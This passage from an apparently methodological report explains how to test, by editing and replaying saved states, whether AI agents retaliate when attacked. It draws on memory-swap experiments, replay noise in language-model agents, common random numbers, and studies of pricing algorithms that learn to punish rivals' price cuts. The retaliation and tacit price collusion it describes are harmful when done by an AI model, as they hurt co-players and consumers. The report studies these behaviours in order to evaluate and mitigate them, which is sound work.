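The same distinction applies to retaliation. Suppose two histories end in the same present, but co-player A hit the focal agent in one and co-player B hit it in the other. If the agent fires at A after A's hit and at B after B's, its memory determines its target. If it always fires at A but takes a slightly different path in each case, its memory affects its actions but not whom it attacks. Replacing the attacker, as in the earlier test, is another way to check for this, but here only the memory differs. Unlike the robots, the agent has no correct target,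 so the researcher compares its choice with the attacker it remembers.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced memories in the middle of ordinary runs and let the robots continue. When given a reconstruction of its own history, Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 runs, and a second policy succeeded in all 48. When given a history that pointed to the other target, both policies failed in all 48 runs and ended at that target every time.

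The effect sometimes took time to appear. After an early replacement, Mem-0's next movements never clearly showed which target it would choose, but every run later went to the target in its memory. A researcher who counts harm for only a few steps after a replacement could similarly miss a grudge.

A small part of an agent's memory can have a large effect on whether it succeeds. Mem-0 stores recent observations along with a separate item called the anchor. In 36 runs of Swap, clearing the whole memory partway through cut successes from 26 to 6, even though the memory then refilled with new observations. Restoring only the original 4,096-byte anchor raised successes to 20, the same number as rebuilding the whole memory. If an agent stored an attack in a similar item, refilling the rest of its memory with new observations would not remove the attack.

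The results were much weaker on real robot arms. The robot chose the correct tray in 6 of 32 runs of Put Back, and in most runs it made no clear choice. Changing the random seed altered the joint movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did, so a few runs would be weak evidence of what such a robot remembers.

### Grudges formed before the saved state

Some agents keep their memory between episodes. An agent that was hit in one game may then attack the same player in the next. Its attack looks like a first strike in the log of the second game, and a saved state from early in that game already contains the memory of being hit.

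Suppose the co-player hits the focal agent in one episode and again at step 40 of the next. In the second episode, the agent causes harm in 60 of 100 unedited replays. Removing the hit at step 40 lowers this to 55, but removing both hits lowers it to 30. A researcher who edited only the second episode would find an effect of 5 percentage points and conclude that the agent was mostly unprovoked.

Old memories can affect an agent's behaviour after they stop being useful. In one test, Wang and colleagues moved the key and the door every 500 steps without clearing the agent's memory. The agent completed a door in 34% of the later layouts, compared with 72% for an agent that carried no summary from earlier steps. They suggest that information from the old layout biased the search, though the test did not show which information. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that one robot system's success rate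 fell from 18.4% to 10.2% when it kept records from earlier episodes.

The researcher should therefore first check what the agent keeps between episodes, including notes and files. If it keeps anything, the cleanest test is to rewind to before the first attack in the earlier episode and run both episodes again. If no saved state goes back that far, the researcher can start the later episode with the memory the agent had before its first episode. This is safer than a mid-episode reset because the agent did once begin an episode with that memory. But it also removes whatever else the agent learned in between, so a memory from a peaceful earlier episode with the same co-player is a better comparison.

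If the agent continues to train between episodes, an attack can also change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its policy. Editing the memory doesn't undo that change, so the researcher also has to restore the earlier weights. Weights and hidden states should come from the same moment. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues) studies a related problem in training, where stored hidden states become stale as the network that produced them changes.

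## Agents that act partly at random

Agents often choose their actions partly at random, so two replays from the same saved state can differ even if nobody has edited anything. Before attributing a difference to an attack, a researcher needs to know how much unedited replays vary.

### Replays with nothing edited

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, which rewrites one speaker's wording in the social-deduction game Werewolf, measured this drift. Seven language-model players vote by day on whom to execute. At night, two secret werewolves choose a victim, and two other players use special powers. Each living player took a turn as the speaker on each day of the 30 games, which gave 289 combinations of speaker and day, and 4,335 replays across two experiments.

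In the first experiment, which varied how simple or rich the speaker's language was, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of night actions differed from the recorded day even when the replay left the messages unedited. In the second, on politeness, the figures were 16.0% and 9.9%. Rewriting the speaker's messages in simpler language in the first experiment changed about 16.3% of votes, only 2.1 percentage points more than the unedited replays (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 4.8). Without the unedited replays for comparison, one vote in six would seem to depend on the speaker's vocabulary.

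Comparing harm rates is a better test of provocation than counting changed outcomes. In the earlier example, the focal agent fires in 60% of unedited replays and 30% of those with the hit removed. Two unedited replays will have different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and an unedited replay and an edited one will have different outcomes 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Removing the hit halves the harm rate but raises the share of changed outcomes by only six percentage points.

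Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, also had to deal with drift. Their benchmark tests how well language models predict the effects of changes to Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. From each eligible saved turn, they run four continuations, or arms:

- an unedited control;
- a recheck, which repeats the control to confirm that the saved game replays in the same way;
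- the real edit, such as raising a civilization's aggression by 90 points;
- a placebo edit, such as raising it by 3.

Li and colleagues compare the real edit with the control rather than with the original game because loading a saved game disturbs it, for example by making the computer players reconsider their form of government. The recheck can't detect every problem. Two unedited runs may match perfectly, while an edited run uses up random numbers in a different order and diverges for that reason alone. Of the 28,968 saved turns they compared, only 13.0% were identical. Placebo runs differed from the control by an average of 0.116 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.259 for runs with a new random seed. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of measurements.

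With this much noise, a single pair of runs is weak evidence of an edit's effect. Assuming the noise follows a bell curve, Li and colleagues estimate that someone who knew the true effect of every edit could predict the direction of the difference between two single runs only about 71% of the time.

Replays can differ even when the agent makes no choices. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that language-model agents operate by writing code. When they seeded the random number generator once at the start, 42 runs passed every check in two fresh attempts. When they reset it before each step, 68 did. Most of the replay failures were minor. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the checks with a single seed, the first difference was in the printed expiry time of a login token. When they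 compared only the databases and the test results, 66 runs matched with a single seed and 70 with a reset before each step.

A different expiry time would matter more with a live agent, because it would change the text the agent reads and might change what it does next. Other differences are invisible at first. In one case, two reconstructed runs had identical databases and gave the same reply to the same password reset request, but they stored different reset codes because their random number generators were in different states. Liu and Lu removed the difference by giving both generators the same seed just before the request.

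### Language models at temperature 0

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains why a hosted language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round results as they add numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. In 16-digit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting the large number can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order of addition. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. According to the paper, specially written software can make the outputs identical whatever the batch.

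The amount of variation depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts at temperature 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from GPT-4o-mini and 9% from Llama 3.1 8B, both older models. Outputs with different wording can still lead to the same actions, so variation in the sequence of actions is more relevant to a replay. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 20 questions. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 70B produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences per question and GPT-5 produced 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the same sequence in all five runs of each question.

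A nonzero temperature doesn't always make an agent's actions vary much. The same study found that Gemini 3 Pro, at a temperature of 0.7, repeated its actions in more than 99% of runs until the researchers also changed a second setting. Some models do not accept a temperature at all. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation lists the setting as unsupported for reasoning models, and that OpenAI's own service returns an error if a request to these models includes it.

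A researcher can therefore measure the variation but often can't eliminate it. Shah reports how often a replay chooses the recorded action instead of assuming that it always will. Temperature 0 also isn't necessarily the right setting for a test of provocation. If the operator will run the agent at a higher temperature, replays at 0 test a different policy, which might never fire in a situation where the real agent fires one time in five.

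### Comparing replays with the record

Researchers who want to explain harm usually choose episodes in which harm occurred, so comparing the record with removal replays overstates the effect of the attack. In the earlier example, this comparison gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while comparing unedited replays with removal replays gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. An agent that ignored hits and fired in 60% of both kinds of replay would seem to have been provoked in 40% of cases if the record were used. Running more replays makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the overstatement.

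The same problem arises with insertion if the researcher chooses peaceful episodes and compares the recorded outcomes with replays that add an attack. The rate of harm then seems to rise from 0 to 0.6, when it really rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Both mistakes make the agent look more easily provoked than it is.

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, repeatedly redraws one step of a failed run and everything after it. For the failure rate, it reports a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for proportions, even near 0% and 100%. For the shift from the recorded run, it reports a bootstrap interval, found by resampling the results many times.

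Comparing the new runs with the recorded run suits Shah's purpose, which is to find the last point at which a new draw could still have rescued the run. If 60% of the new runs also fail, the 40-point shift measures how much the failure depended on luck from that step on. It doesn't measure the effect of an attack, since nobody has removed one. A researcher who also removes an attack needs to use the redrawn runs as the baseline instead of the recorded run.

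*ReplayRCA* uses replays with nothing changed as a baseline, which matters even for failures that seem consistent. The study began with 78 failures in which the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. In 16 of them, the agent succeeded in at least two of five unchanged replays.

The selection error can return when a researcher screens episodes with a few replays. Suppose the true harm rate is 60% from every saved state, and the researcher keeps states in which at least four of five unedited replays contain harm. About a third of the states pass, and their average harm rate in those replays is 85%. If the researcher uses the same replays as the control, 25 percentage points of the apparent effect come from the screening. The control should be a new set of unedited replays from the states that passed.

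### Giving both replays the same luck

Unedited replays remove the bias but leave a lot of noise. One way to reduce the noise is to use the same random draws in the edited and unedited replays.

Suppose the focal agent's program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and fires if the number is below 0.6 after a hit, or below 0.3 without one. If both replays in a pair use the same number, the agent fires in both when the number is below 0.3, only after the hit when it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and in neither when it is higher. With this technique, called common random numbers, any difference between the two replays comes from the hit.

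Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula for the variance of the estimated effect. Let Y₁ be 1 if harm follows with the hit left in and 0 if not, let Y₀ be the same with the hit removed, and let M be the number of pairs:

Var(estimate) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

The covariance is positive when the two replays tend to have the same outcome. In the example, the variances are 0.24 and 0.21. Both replays contain harm in 30% of pairs, compared with 18% if the draws were independent, so the covariance is 0.12. The figure in brackets falls from 0.45 to 0.21, so the researcher needs fewer than half as many replays. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that some simulations of health and disease needed less than a tenth as many runs.

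Starting both replays with the same seed is not enough to give matching events the same random numbers. Most random number generators produce one long stream, and each event takes the next number from it. If the edit adds or removes a single draw, every later event gets a different number from the one it got in the unedited replay.

In the apple game, the program might need a random number to choose where the focal agent returns after a hit. Without the hit, it doesn't need one. Suppose the next three numbers in the stream are 0.81, 0.12 and 0.47.

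| Random number | Its use with the hit left in | Its use with the hit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | where the agent returns | whether an apple grows back |
| 0.12 | whether an apple grows back | whether the agent fires |
| 0.47 | whether the agent fires | the next event |

With the hit left in, the agent fires because 0.47 is below 0.6. With the hit removed, it fires because 0.12 is below 0.3, so it seems it would have fired anyway. But if this replay had reused 0.47, the agent would not have fired, because 0.47 is above 0.3.

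Buffalo and colleagues describe the same fault in simulated epidemics. If a simulation gives people a vaccine that never works, but draws a random number to check whether it worked, that extra draw changes who falls ill later. The average effect over many seeds is still correct, but the two runs in a pair no longer use the same random numbers for the same events, and the comparison can be noisier than with independent draws.

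Their solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event. For example, the number for the focal agent's action at step 55 would be calculated from the seed, the agent's name, the word "action" and the number 55, so other events can't change it. An older method gives each kind of event its own stream of random numbers, such as one for apples and one for each agent. This is simpler but only partly effective, because an extra draw still changes the numbers used for every later event of the same kind.

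The name must include the step number. Otherwise the agent would get the same random number at every step, and an agent that fires with a probability of 2% would fire either at every step or never. Liu and Lu reset the generator to a fixed seed before each step, which was suitable for reproducing their recorded runs but would give every step of a new run the same random numbers. The name must also exclude anything that the edit can change, such as the number of apples left.

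Choosing names means deciding which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who has an appointment with one health worker in the first run and another in the second. The chance of infection stays the same if it is tied to the appointment, but changes if it is tied to the pair of people. Similarly, in the apple game, the focal agent misses 12 steps after a hit, so its 43rd decision comes later than it would have without the hit. The researcher can match decisions by step or by their place in the sequence. Matching by step seems more natural, since the apples and the co-player also change with each step, but no calculation can show that it is right.

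Matching is even harder with language models, because once an edit has changed the text, the 200th word of one reply has no counterpart in the other. Shah leaves common random numbers as a future refinement for this reason. The Werewolf study partly matched its replays. The control and rewritten replays shared stored responses up to the speaker's first rewritten message, then sampled separately.

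### Why the harm rates do not settle a single case

When a researcher removes the hit but keeps the recorded random draws, whether a recorded shot still occurs depends on how the program uses those draws. The three programs below have the same harm rates but different probabilities of necessity. The table gives outcomes per 100 cases.

| How the program decides | Fires either way | Fires only after a hit | Fires only without a hit | Never fires | Probability of necessity |
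|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number: fires below 0.6 after a hit, below 0.3 without | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Separate numbers for the two situations | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 0.7 |
| One number: fires below 0.6 after a hit, above 0.7 without | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1 |

All three agents fire in 60 cases after a hit and in 30 without one, so ordinary replays could not distinguish them, however many were run. The first agent is the one described earlier, for which a hit never prevents a shot. For the second, whether it fires after a hit is unrelated to whether it would have fired without one. Without the hit, it would not have fired in 70% of all cases, and therefore in 70% of the cases where it fired after one. The random draws that make the third agent fire after a hit never make it fire without one, so all its shots after a hit depended on the hit.

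The probability of necessity can't be lower than 0.5 with these rates. At most 30 of the 60 shots could have happened anyway, because the agent fires in only 30 cases without a hit. It can be as high as 1, because there are 70 peaceful cases without a hit, more than enough to include all 60. Tian and Pearl give the general formula. If p₁ is the harm rate with the attack and p₀ the rate without it, then

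max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

These bounds are provably the narrowest possible without a further assumption. The formula requires that nothing else made both the attack and the harm more likely. This condition holds for replays from one saved state if the two players' random draws are independent.

The bounds are often useful. If the agent fires in only 5% of replays without a hit, the probability of necessity is at least 0.92, whatever program it runs. If it fires in 55%, the probability could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.75, so the replays provide little information about the recorded shot. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. This standard is cautious because the probability of necessity must then be above one half, provided nothing else explains the increase.

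A researcher who wants one number has to assume something about how the draws work. The simplest assumption is that a hit never prevents a shot, which gives 0.5. With more than two possible actions, this is not enough to say what the agent would have done instead. Suppose the outcome depends on one decision among three actions:

| | Fire | Step away | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
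| Without a hit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One option is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced for this kind of question in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The program draws a separate random number for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the logarithm of that action's probability and picks the action with the highest total, so each action is chosen with exactly its original probability. To find out what would have happened without the hit, the researcher keeps random numbers consistent with the recorded action, changes only the probabilities, and picks the highest total again.

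The Gumbel-max model follows a rule that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can switch to another action only if that action has become more likely relative to the recorded one. Removing the hit cuts the probability of firing to half its value and the probability of stepping away to a third of its value. An agent that fired after the hit therefore wouldn't have stepped away without it, though it might have waited. The model gives a probability of necessity of 0.52. This is slightly above 0.5 because, in the model, a hit prevents a few shots by making the agent step away.

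Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume noise monotonicity. The researcher puts the actions in a fixed order, and a higher random number can never lead to an earlier action. With the order "fire, wait, step away", the agent fires when the number is below 0.6 after a hit and below 0.3 without one, so the probability of necessity is 0.5. With the order "step away, fire, wait", it fires when the number is between 0.3 and 0.9 after a hit and between 0.1 and 0.4 without one. These ranges overlap only between 0.3 and 0.4, so the probability of necessity is 0.83.

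Both orders obey counterfactual stability, as the Gumbel-max model does. Counterfactual stability therefore excludes some strange answers but still allows more than one, as Triantafyllou and colleagues also point out. Noise monotonicity gives a single answer, but only after the researcher has chosen an order. When there are just two outcomes, either assumption implies that if a hit makes firing more likely overall, it never prevents a shot, and the answer is 0.5.

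No experiment can show which assumption is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any set of probabilities in the decision processes they study, so the assumption affects only the answers about what would have happened, including the 82% figure in their sepsis example.

Oberst and Sontag faced a further difficulty because they had to learn a model of the patients from 1,000 recorded cases. In about 10% of cases, the patient died but the model predicted that a new treatment policy would have led to discharge. The new policy was actually worse than the original one. The model had no information about blood sugar, so it predicted recovery for patients whose blood sugar was dangerously low. Replays in the original simulator avoid this problem because they use the world's actual rules.

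For a recorded shot in a simulation, the researcher can report the bounds and add the result of the replay with the original draws, as a fact about that program only. Someone deciding whether to release the agent seldom needs either, because the harm rates predict how often the agent will do harm with and without attacks, and those rates are the same for every program in the first table.

### How many replays, and from how many episodes

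With 100 independent replays of each kind and harm rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.17 to 0.43. That is enough to show that the hit has an effect, but not whether the effect is modest or large.

Small effects need far more replays, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. A researcher needs about 1,600 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 when both rates are near one half. Common random numbers could reduce this to about 150 pairs if the draws stay perfectly aligned and a hit never prevents a shot. Sharing the draws would instead increase the noise with a program like the third in the earlier table, so a small trial to check the covariance is worth running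 first.

A few replays give only a rough estimate of how often harm would occur in one episode. *ReplayRCA* continues each run five times. Even if all five continuations contained harm, the Wilson interval for the true rate of harm would extend from 57% to 100%. The study can still draw conclusions because it averages over 62 failures.

For a claim about the agent in general, the independent units are episodes rather than individual replays. The replays from one saved state all share the same map, positions and memories, so running more of them gives a better estimate of the effect in that state but no information about other states.

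Suppose the true effect of a hit varies across episodes with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher can run at most 1,000 replays of each kind.

| Design | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|
| 10 episodes, 100 replays of each kind from each | 0.067 |
| 100 episodes, 10 replays of each kind from each | 0.029 |
| Either design, wrongly treating all replays as independent | 0.021 |

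Spreading the same number of replays over 100 episodes reduces the error by more than half. In the first design, a researcher who ignored the grouping would report an error less than a third of its real size.

Several saved states from one episode are not independent. The Werewolf study had 289 combinations of speaker and day, but they came from only 30 games. To calculate confidence intervals, the study randomly resampled whole games 2,000 times, keeping the results from each game together. Its significance test likewise reversed the sign of all the differences from a game at once.

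Reusing replays can also make results look too certain. Shah's method divides blame among steps by comparing many combinations of them, and it runs new replays each time a combination comes up. Storing and reusing the first results would shrink the calculated error towards zero without improving the estimate.

The number of comparisons also affects whether a result is statistically significant. In the Werewolf study, simple language changed 4.2 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, with an interval from 1.3 to 7.3. This was one of 15 tests, and although it would have been significant on its own, none of the 15 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. A study of provocation can easily reach 15 tests by combining three edits with five horizons, so the researcher should name one main comparison before running any replays.

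Even 100 episodes from one trained agent count as a single case if the claim is about the training method rather than that agent. Two agents trained the same way from different random seeds may learn different responses to a hit, so the researcher has to train several agents and treat each as one unit.

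## Whether the agent responds to attacks or to any disturbance

Enough replays can show that an attack makes harm more likely, but not that the agent responds to attacks in particular, because it might do the same harm after any unusual event. Research on pricing algorithms has dealt with this problem most closely, because economists have been inserting provocations into simulated markets for years.

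### A forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm chooses from 15 prices, and its program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. If both firms charge the competitive price of about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.93.

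The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of previous prices and a column for every price it could charge next, which makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with future profit counting for 5% less per period. After each period, the program updates one entry:

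new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.2, the new estimate is about 6.03. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

After training, the firms' average profit was 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs carry on. When the price had been 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, usually costing the firm that made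 it 3–4% of its discounted profit.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Programs without memory, which could not punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. After a small forced cut, both firms also cut their prices below the forced level before recovering, which is further than a mechanical return to normal would suggest.

Other papers have adopted this reading. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that all price paths in one market pass through a low-price state and then return to a single high-price state. It describes this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar analyses to language models that set prices.

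However, *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same sequence of prices after a forced cut.

### The same response to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off, and repeated the forced cut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from a starting price of 1.78. In 1,006 pairs, both programs then returned to their earlier prices.

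They also forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which gains the rival customers. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price in response, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price wars follow rises as well as cuts. They also found that some programs settle on prices that are worse for both firms than the competitive ones, and punish moves away from those prices.

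A forced price cut provokes a price war in 99% of pairs, but a forced price rise, which favours the rival, also provokes one in 94%. Testing only the cut would have missed this. The response to the rise also rules out ordinary competition as the explanation, because a firm that expected its rival to keep charging more would normally raise its own price a little.

The likely reason is that the programs have little experience with unusual prices. As random exploration fades during training, they spend nearly all their time near one pair of prices, so most entries in the table keep their initial values or are updated only a few times. A Q-learning table also has separate entries for each price, so a program can't apply what it learns about a price of 1.78 to a price of 1.82. A forced rise and a forced cut both move the program to rows it has barely learned.

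### What the return to normal shows

Once learning is off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle at one pair or repeat a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the path from every starting point. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

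Untrained pairs, whose tables were filled with random numbers, returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods instead of 5. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a return alone is weak evidence of a learned punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and say that with a single final pattern, the path after a cut and the path after a rise cannot differ. That is too strong, because only the endings have to be the same. A firm could drop its price after a cut but not after a rise, and still return to the same price in both cases. The forced rise was therefore a necessary test, because the single final pattern does not determine its result.

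Even together, the two findings don't rule out punishment. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price if their prices matched last period, and the competitive price otherwise. Every starting point leads back to the monopoly price within two periods, and a rise triggers the same one-period price war as a cut. Yet this rule does deter cuts, because in this market undercutting the monopoly price earns a firm at most about 0.07 extra in the period of the cut, and the price war costs it about 0.11 in the next.

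Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual price, so they also checked whether departures are profitable. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%), which confirms the earlier result. On average it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then calculated the most profitable plan, which may involve several departures in a row, against each program's fixed strategy. These plans earned 17.5% more than the programs did. The price wars would therefore deter a firm that considered only a single cut, but not one that could work out the best plan.

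This result is important for competition law but has less bearing on retaliation. An agent may retaliate after every attack and still be worth attacking, for example if the attacker gains more than it loses. The forced rise is more informative for a test of provocation because it shows what the response depends on.

### Strangers and hand-built punishers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs to test whether each program had a strategy of its own. They measured prices with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.669 for programs that had trained together and 0.134 for programs that had not. The average was about the same, 0.138, when the newly paired programs had each settled on the same price in their original pairs.

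Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted to each other. Both experiments suggest that the high prices depend on the particular pair of programs. They don't show that a program ignored its old partner's price cuts, since a response to those cuts can be real and still work only with that partner.

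Another test used an opponent that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price once anyone undercuts it. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and never returned to high prices. This shows that an opponent that punishes does not deter most programs, but it does not show whether the programs punish others.

To check that a table of this size could hold a punishment rule, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules into tables by hand. One charged the competitive price for as long as the rival undercut it, and the other switched to that price permanently after the first cut. When a scripted rival cut its price for five periods, the first rule punished it for exactly five periods, and the second never stopped. So the trained programs could have represented rules like these but had learned something else.

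### The case for learned punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defend their original reading in *Algorithmic Collusion*, where they maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The two sides disagree partly about what a strategy has to deter to count as collusive. It is well established that the programs respond to a single price cut, and both sides find that such a cut is rarely profitable.

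*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) adds evidence from a market where demand changes each period and the programs can see the changes. When the programs gave enough weight to future profit, every price cut Ye tested lost money on average. After a cut, prices fell quickly, often to the competitive level, stayed low for some time, and then jumped back. This sudden switch looks more like a punishment phase than the gradual recovery in the original study did. But Ye tested only price cuts, so the results can't show whether a price rise would have had the same effect.

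More advanced programs may also behave differently. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. After 50,000 periods, 36% of forced one-period cuts were unprofitable. In a run that Frick presents as typical, each firm charged low prices when the other's were low and high prices when they were high. After small departures, prices returned to a high level, but after large ones they settled close to the competitive price. The firms' response in that run depended on what the rival did, unlike that of most Q-learning pairs.

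Frick reports punishment in all the runs where the cut was unprofitable, but selecting runs this way favours those with a harsh response. Frick holds that a rise to the monopoly price also disrupts the arrangement and "should therefore be punished". If so, a collusive strategy requires a price war after a rise. The hypothetical rule above shows that this position is coherent, but under it a reader can no longer infer from the word "punishment" whether the rival did anything harmful.

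### Punishment as a difference in behaviour

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, give punishment a formal definition. They compare how a firm acts after its rival has defected with how it acts after its rival has cooperated, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σₐ |π(a | defection) − π(a | cooperation)|

Here π(a | defection) is the probability that the firm takes action a after a defection, and the sum covers all its possible actions. TV is 0 if the firm acts the same way in both cases, and 1 if it never takes the same action in both. The firm has a punishment strategy if TV is above a chosen threshold.

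When there are only two possible outcomes, total variation distance (TV) equals the size of the difference in harm rates used throughout this report. If the focal agent in the apple game fires in 60% of replays after a hit and in 30% of replays without one, TV is ½ × (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.4 − 0.7|) = 0.3.

The definition depends on what counts as a defection. Suppose one firm drops its price after any change by its rival, and another does so only after a cut. Comparing their behaviour after each event gives these distances:

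| Comparison | Drops its price after any change | Drops its price only after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| After a cut and after the usual price | 1 | 1 |
| After a rise and after the usual price | 1 | 0 |
| After a cut and after a rise | 0 | 1 |

One criterion that Sivachandran and Paleja propose counts every departure from the usual price as a defection, including a rise. If half the departures are cuts and half are rises, the first firm scores 1 and the second only 0.5, so the less selective firm looks like the stronger punisher. In their experiments, they instead count a price below the recent median as a defection, so a rise counts as cooperation. If rises make up a tenth of the cooperative periods, the first firm scores 0.9 and the second 1. Both firms count as punishers under either criterion, unless the threshold is very high. Only the direct comparison between a cut and a rise, in the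 last row of the table, distinguishes them.

Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that, in a two-player game, a punishment that keeps prices away from the competitive level must produce a distance of at least

(1 − δ) × (loss from punishment) / (highest profit − lowest profit)

where the loss is the discounted profit that punishment costs the firm that defected. A distance of zero therefore rules out such a punishment, but a large distance doesn't prove that one exists. The Q-learning pairs would have a large distance because they respond to cuts, even though most respond to rises too.

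Sivachandran and Paleja use the distance to train programs that do not retaliate, by subtracting a penalty from a program's reward when its behaviour depends on whether the rival defected. After a forced cut, the rival of an ordinary program also cut, while a program trained with the penalty did not respond. This is useful for checking a test, as described below, but it is not independent evidence that ordinary programs learn to punish, because Sivachandran and Paleja take that assumption from the earlier work.

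Looking only at responses to a rival can also miss a player's response to its own actions. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that programs can learn "self-punishment" schemes, so checking whether they respond to competitors' prices may not be enough to detect collusion. Calvano and colleagues similarly found that after a small forced price cut, the firm that made it lowered its price again once it was free to choose. In an attack replay, the co-player may behave differently because it remembers firing. If a fight follows, the researcher should check who fired next before attributing all of it to the focal agent.

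### Controls for an attack replay

The pricing experiments suggest several edits to the apple game besides removing the hit, all made from the same saved state. The table shows in how many of 100 replays each of three hypothetical agents would fire at the co-player.

| What the co-player does | Agent that responds to being hit | Agent that responds to any disturbance | Agent that responds to any attack it sees |
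|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hits the focal agent | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Spins on the spot | 30 | 58 | 30 |
| Leaves an apple for the focal agent | 27 | 57 | 27 |
| Hits a bystander | 31 | 59 | 58 |

The first two rows are identical for all three agents, so the basic test can't distinguish them.

A placebo edit makes a co-player do something surprising but harmless, such as spinning on the spot. If this increases the focal agent's harm as much as a hit does, preventing attacks will not make the agent safe, because a co-player with a fault or an odd habit could also trigger the harm. If it has no effect, the response depends on something more specific than surprise. The placebo should be about as rare in training as a hit, or the agent may ignore it because it is familiar. The agent must also be able to see it. The tiny edits in the Freeciv benchmark described earlier are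 instead used to measure how far replays drift when almost nothing changes.

Many agents will respond partly to the attack itself and partly to the disturbance. If the agent fires in 50 of 100 replays after the surprise, 20 of the 30 points come from disturbance and only 10 are specific to the hit. With 100 replays of each kind, the margin of error on those 10 points is about 14, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the hit had any effect beyond the disturbance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 replays of each kind, so it is better to plan for this comparison from the start than to add a few placebo runs at the end.

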